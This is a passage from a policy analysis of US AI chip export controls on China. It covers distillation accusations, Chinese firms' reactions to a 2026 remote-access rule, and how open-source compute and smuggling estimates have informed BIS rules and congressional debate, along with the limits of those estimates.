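American companies and the White House have accused Chinese developers of distillation on a massive scale, and federal agencies have accused six companies of it. McGuire pointed out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many Claude-written texts on the public internet. Some of the accusers also have a commercial interest. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the shrinking gap while urging tighter export controls on its Chinese competitors. Other analysts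 think efficiency explains part of Chinese developers' progress, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Distillation might also explain K3's uneven results. A developer can copy only the answers the American model gives, and the public versions of the leading models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. K3's weakness in that field fits this explanation, though Moonshot may have put less effort into it.

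### Chinese firms after November 2026

Chinese companies made their clearest statements yet about what they stood to lose after the November 2026 rule on remote access. Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that all Chinese companies would have less advanced compute, regardless of when they had started leasing or building abroad, and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its overseas data centre plans, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). In October, the Institute for Progress had estimated that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

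Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). To estimate the effect on the model gap, suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind at release. With a release every six months, the company's best model is four to ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every twelve months, it is four to sixteen months behind, or ten on average. The average gap would therefore grow by three months for Moonshot, but by less for Chinese developers as a group if another of them published a better model between Moonshot's releases.

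Executives have reasons to exaggerate in such statements. A company that expects to miss a deadline can blame Washington, and one that wants the rule relaxed gains from describing the damage. But listed companies usually want to reassure their shareholders, and these statements do the opposite. They also agree with Liang's 2024 complaint. The statements suggest that the earlier controls did less than they might have, because companies could still rent chips they were unable to buy. Moonshot's K3 succeeded under those looser conditions.

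The next Chinese models will not show the effect of the November rule in isolation either, because OpenAI and Anthropic were making distillation harder in the same months. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told Reuters that better American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay it, and that the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a 750-billion-parameter model and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times that size. Moonshot reportedly turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, analysts will have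 to work out how much of the delay came from having fewer chips and how much from having less access to American models' outputs.

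## How much did open estimates shape the rules, and what are the risks of relying on them?

BIS has acknowledged in writing that open-source reporting influenced some of its chip rules, most clearly in October 2023. That reporting described what Chinese companies were doing, such as buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. No BIS rule is known to cite an outside estimate of how many chips China holds, smuggles or rents. Those estimates have played a larger part in Congress and in public debate, where people often quote them without their uncertainty ranges.

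### What BIS has acknowledged

| Rule | Evidence BIS acknowledged | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first chip limits | An intelligence assessment and earlier BIS notices | China's military aims |
| October 2023, revised limits | Open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence | Chips outside the limits, foreign subsidiaries and overseas data centres |
| December 2024, HBM and equipment | Open-source and unclassified information | Chinese efforts to replace foreign chipmaking equipment |
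| January 2025, AI Diffusion Framework | Government threat reports and unnamed "leading AI researchers" | Dangers of advanced models, and compute as a measure of performance |
| January 2025, foundry checks | Open-source reporting, public comments and industry analysis | How well the earlier controls worked |
| January 2026, H200-class chips | None for the speed and bandwidth limits | – |
| November 2026, remote access | None for the amount of compute rented | – |

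The strongest evidence that open sources shaped the rules is in the 2023 rule itself, where BIS wrote that it was responding to concerns that had "come to light through open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community". This is better evidence than a match in dates or an official's later recollection because the agency was explaining its own decision when it published it. BIS didn't say which of the three sources had alerted it to the chips just outside the limits, but for the foreign subsidiaries and overseas data centres, it credited "credible open source reporting" alone.

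The 2022 rule contains nothing comparable. BIS quoted the intelligence agencies' 2021 threat assessment on China's nuclear arsenal and its own earlier notices restricting Chinese supercomputer centres. The forecasts it published were of extra licence applications, with 1,600 a year expected for chips and related products and five for supercomputers.

The policy's aim may explain why BIS could do without an estimate of China's compute. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the United States would now try to keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies, rather than a lead of just a couple of generations. Officials can't maintain a fixed lead without knowing how advanced China's technology is, but to maximize the lead they mainly need to know which American chips are best, and manufacturers publish their chips' performance. The close match between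 the 2022 threshold and the A100's score fits this explanation.

By January 2026 BIS needed an estimate of compute stocks because it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States, but it did not publish one.

### Estimates in Congress

Open estimates have a clearer route into Congress. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith cited the Institute for Progress's estimate of Huawei's output. Researchers also time their work for lawmakers. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* presented evidence from Chinese military procurement documents before a House Foreign Affairs Committee session on 22 April 2026. The committee was to discuss a package of bills to tighten restrictions on China's access to American chips, chipmaking equipment and other AI technology.

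These records show that members of Congress received the evidence, but not that it changed anyone's vote. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, before either public estimate of rented compute appeared, so those estimates could not have influenced that vote. ChinaTalk's article mentions criminal charges from March 2026, and King's estimate came out later still.

### CSET's study of military purchases

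CSET's *Silicon Twist*, from mid-2022, is the best candidate for an early influence on the chip limits. Its researchers read thousands of public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. According to Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China’s Path to AI Superiority* (2022), they found 97 records of AI chip purchases. American companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel had designed nearly all the chips, and factories in Taiwan or South Korea had made them. The researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

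The Chinese military often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies and obtained chips through intermediaries. CSET concluded that export controls on specific buyers were "likely insufficient", because regulators would struggle to track the chips and the many possible sellers.

A few months later, BIS required a licence for advanced chips sent to any buyer in China. It gave a similar reason for a related control on chip factories, saying that China's fusion of civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which goods were for military use. But BIS acted alone, although CSET had advised coordinating new controls with allies, particularly Taiwan and South Korea.

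The published study also can't have prompted work on the rule, because BIS officials said they began developing the rule in spring 2022, and Defense One reported the study as newly released in July. The study may still have helped officials settle or defend the rule's final form.

CSET could also have influenced the rules through its former staff. Jason Matheny, its founding director, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, joined the White House in 2021. Saif Khan, who had written CSET papers on AI chips and export controls, joined the National Security Council staff. This route is plausible because BIS officials said that information from the council in January 2022 had informed their work on the rule. Nobody has disclosed what the information was or who prepared it, so the link between CSET's research and the thresholds remains unproven.

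### Who else BIS consulted

The fullest official account of how BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules is *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in December 2024. According to the report, BIS drew on public comments about emerging technologies that it had collected in 2018. To set technical specifications, it consulted experts in companies and in federal agencies, including the Energy Department. GAO's account of these steps does not mention a think tank or a published estimate.

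BIS also asked one of its technical advisory committees how to minimise disruption to the market. The committees later helped revise the limits, so industry's influence on the 2023 thresholds is much better documented than any researcher's. But BIS says it shares the background to its controls with the committees, particularly in closed sessions, so outsiders can't tell what figures the members bring or whether those figures come from open research.

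Formal comments helped change the wording of the chip test in 2023, but there is little sign that they changed its purpose. One commenter cited research showing that Chinese military systems mainly used older chips made in China, which US controls would do little to affect. BIS conceded that some weapons may not rely on the most advanced chips, but answered that such chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used in weapons design.

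The AI Diffusion Framework drew 67 comments, according to the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Two days before the comment period was due to end, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Officials' later accounts mostly describe disagreements over policy. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. An estimate of China's compute would not have settled that dispute, because the two sides differed on how much trade to give up.

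Contact with think tanks is easy to document but hard to interpret. Estevez discussed the 2022 rule at CNAS three weeks after its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of events. By then he was explaining the rule rather than taking advice on it.

For cloud computing, the order of events is more suggestive of influence. In May 2023, CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* pointed out that the controls did not cover cloud services. Five months later, BIS asked cloud providers to comment on possible new rules, including requirements to identify their customers. But CNAS was citing a press report that a Chinese company had accessed controlled chips through a cloud provider, so CNAS and BIS may both have been reacting to the same kind of news.

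### Open estimates, intelligence and company data

Government analysts can use everything outsiders use, along with intelligence and confidential company records. ChinaTalk's writers hoped that the government secretly had a better estimate than theirs. But by law, BIS must withhold some kinds of company information from the public unless it decides that release is in the national interest. For example, GAO reported that BIS had received 66 applications under the notification procedure for slower chips, but did not give the details of the chip and buyer that each one contained.

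Under the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS would have collected much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have required an exporter using the same procedure to report the buyer's approvals over the previous 12 months and, if the chips were going into a cluster, the cluster's total TPP and whether outside customers would use it. BIS could have used these records to check outsiders' estimates of large Chinese clusters, at least for chips sold lawfully.

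Better access to information doesn't always produce a better estimate. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave Congress an estimate of Huawei's 2025 output that was about a quarter of the most detailed open estimates. He did not publish the calculation, so nobody outside government could check which chips it covered. SemiAnalysis published the outline of its count, so readers could see that it included dies from Taiwan.

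Open sources are also incomplete. CSET studied public contracts, and eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China, says report* noted that classified purchases might show a different balance. The military has most reason to classify its most sensitive purchases, so a study of public contracts is likely to miss the ones that matter most, which intelligence agencies are better placed to find. CSET acknowledged that it had only "a limited view" and urged the government to collect more open-source material in Chinese.

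In the 2023 rule, BIS also invited the public to send specific information on what Chinese suppliers could make. Open and secret evidence are therefore most useful together, particularly for Chinese chip production, where company reports and teardowns reveal a good deal. The missing facts about smuggling and compute rental are mostly in private records. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

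### Do published limits help designers avoid them?

A company that knows the exact limit can design a chip to stay just outside it, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. That risk comes mainly from the rules themselves, since Nvidia could calculate the scores of its own chips without outside estimates.

BIS can keep a limit out of the public rules by notifying companies individually. Under the 2022 supercomputer controls, for instance, BIS may tell a company orally that it needs a licence, as long as BIS follows up in writing within two working days. But the company still has to know the limit to obey it, and the limit may not stay private for long. Nvidia told investors about the April 2025 notice on the H20, including the memory and interconnect criteria, six days after receiving it.

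Private notices would also leave other chipmakers and foreign factories unsure what the rules are. When it introduced the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS cited a requirement in the Export Control Reform Act that its rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". A better defence is to make designing around the limit less rewarding. The performance density test does this, as does the January 2026 condition that a chip must already be on sale in the United States.

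### Do published methods help smugglers?

Smugglers can read what researchers publish about how they found smuggled chips. For its 2024 investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS searched Chinese procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that would contain them. It also found trade records of a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

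Smugglers who read C4ADS's findings can describe their next servers differently, and buyers can leave the chip's name out of their tenders. When C4ADS announced the findings to accompany the newspaper's article, it was too early to know whether anyone would do so.

The danger of publishing a detection method depends on how hard the evidence is to hide. Labels are easy to change, so a search for product names may stop working soon after someone describes it. Hiding a data centre from satellites is much harder, because Huawei would have to disguise the cooling equipment on its roofs or find another way to get rid of the heat.

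Publication can also stop a scheme, as SemiAnalysis believes happened when suppliers were attaching HBM to dummy chips. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing totals and general methods and giving company names and exact search terms only to investigators, but other researchers then can't fully check the work.

### Choosing the convenient figure

When estimates differ by a factor of ten, people on each side of an argument can find one that suits them. Kessler's low figure for Huawei's output in 2025 supported the view that the controls were working, while the forecast of a few million chips for 2026 supported the argument for selling the H200.

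Accurate figures can mislead when people quote them without explaining what they include. A defender of the controls can say that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, and a critic can say that China has access to 14%, without either specifying which chips are counted. An audience that hears only one of these figures can't tell how much of the disagreement is about facts.

People can use the same study to support opposite arguments. eeNews Europe presented CSET's procurement study as a warning about an embargo, but a supporter of a ban could use it to show that the Chinese military depended on American designs. Both readings have some basis, because a military that relies on American chips is vulnerable to a ban but also has a strong reason to develop substitutes.

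### Losing the range

People often omit the ranges when they repeat estimates of smuggling. ChinaTalk correctly reported CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024 with its very wide 90% interval. A few sentences later, it left out the interval and wrote that "roughly 140,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2024", as if that were a measurement. It included the range again when it calculated its total for smuggled chips.

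The range of CNAS's estimate matters as well as its median. If the results follow a lognormal curve with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000, there is about a one-in-four chance that smugglers moved more than 280,000 chips, and the same chance that they moved fewer than 70,000. The curve's average is about 260,000, nearly twice the median, because the curve includes a small chance of very high numbers. An official weighing the cost of more inspectors against the expected number of smuggled chips should use the average.

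A median estimate can also change sharply without any change in smuggling. When news broke of the alleged Supermicro scheme, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its model, and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A reader who saw only the two medians might mistake new information about shipments made months earlier for a 30% increase in smuggling.

### Dependence on Epoch AI

Many estimates in this field start from Epoch AI's data. ChinaTalk, the Federal Reserve economists and the Institute for Progress all used it, and it supplied about 40% of ChinaTalk's total for China. If Epoch AI makes a mistake, several apparently separate studies may repeat it and seem to confirm one another.

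In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its ownership dataset counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The dataset assigns Nvidia's chips to named companies, including Oracle, and puts the remainder in a group called "Other", but Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from that remainder. The error added about 1 million H100e to the world total, roughly as much compute as the dataset then showed Chinese companies owning.

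The effect on China's share was small, because 1 million H100e is 4.8% of a world total of 21 million and 5% of a total of 20 million. The error would have been much larger for anyone studying the "Other" group alone. King, for instance, had to sort through that group to estimate the size of the cloud rental market.

Epoch AI published the correction with an explanation, and its ownership total now matches the total in its separate dataset on chip sales. Anyone could have compared the two totals, which is an advantage of open data. If an intelligence agency made the same mistake in a classified estimate, far fewer people would be able to notice. ChinaTalk also published the code for its smuggling model, so a critic can change an assumption and rerun the model.

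Open data makes errors easier to find, but they can still go unnoticed if nobody checks. Corrections also don't automatically reach the articles and speeches that quoted the old figure. Analysts can guard against both problems by recording the date of the data and comparing the result with an estimate from different evidence, such as customs records.

### Authors and funders with a view

Many of the people who produce these estimates also want a particular policy. C4ADS said in its announcement that it would keep working to "undermine China's access to products that enable its mass surveillance campaigns". Chris McGuire, who published low estimates of Huawei's output and defended the controls at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. On the other side, Nvidia's executives, who are asking for permission to sell in China, describe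 Chinese competition as strong.

Some of the research groups also share a funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned about the risks of advanced AI, paid for the founding of CSET and has been a major funder of Epoch AI. The shared funding may affect which questions researchers study and which assumptions they leave unchallenged, though it does not make their figures wrong.

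Bias is easier to spot in reported figures than in assumptions. Readers can check a chip's speed against a datasheet or a company's revenue against its accounts, but they will find it much harder to challenge a judgment about what share of smuggling investigators detect. An author could report every known case accurately and still reach an alarming total by assuming a low detection rate, or a reassuring one by assuming a high rate.
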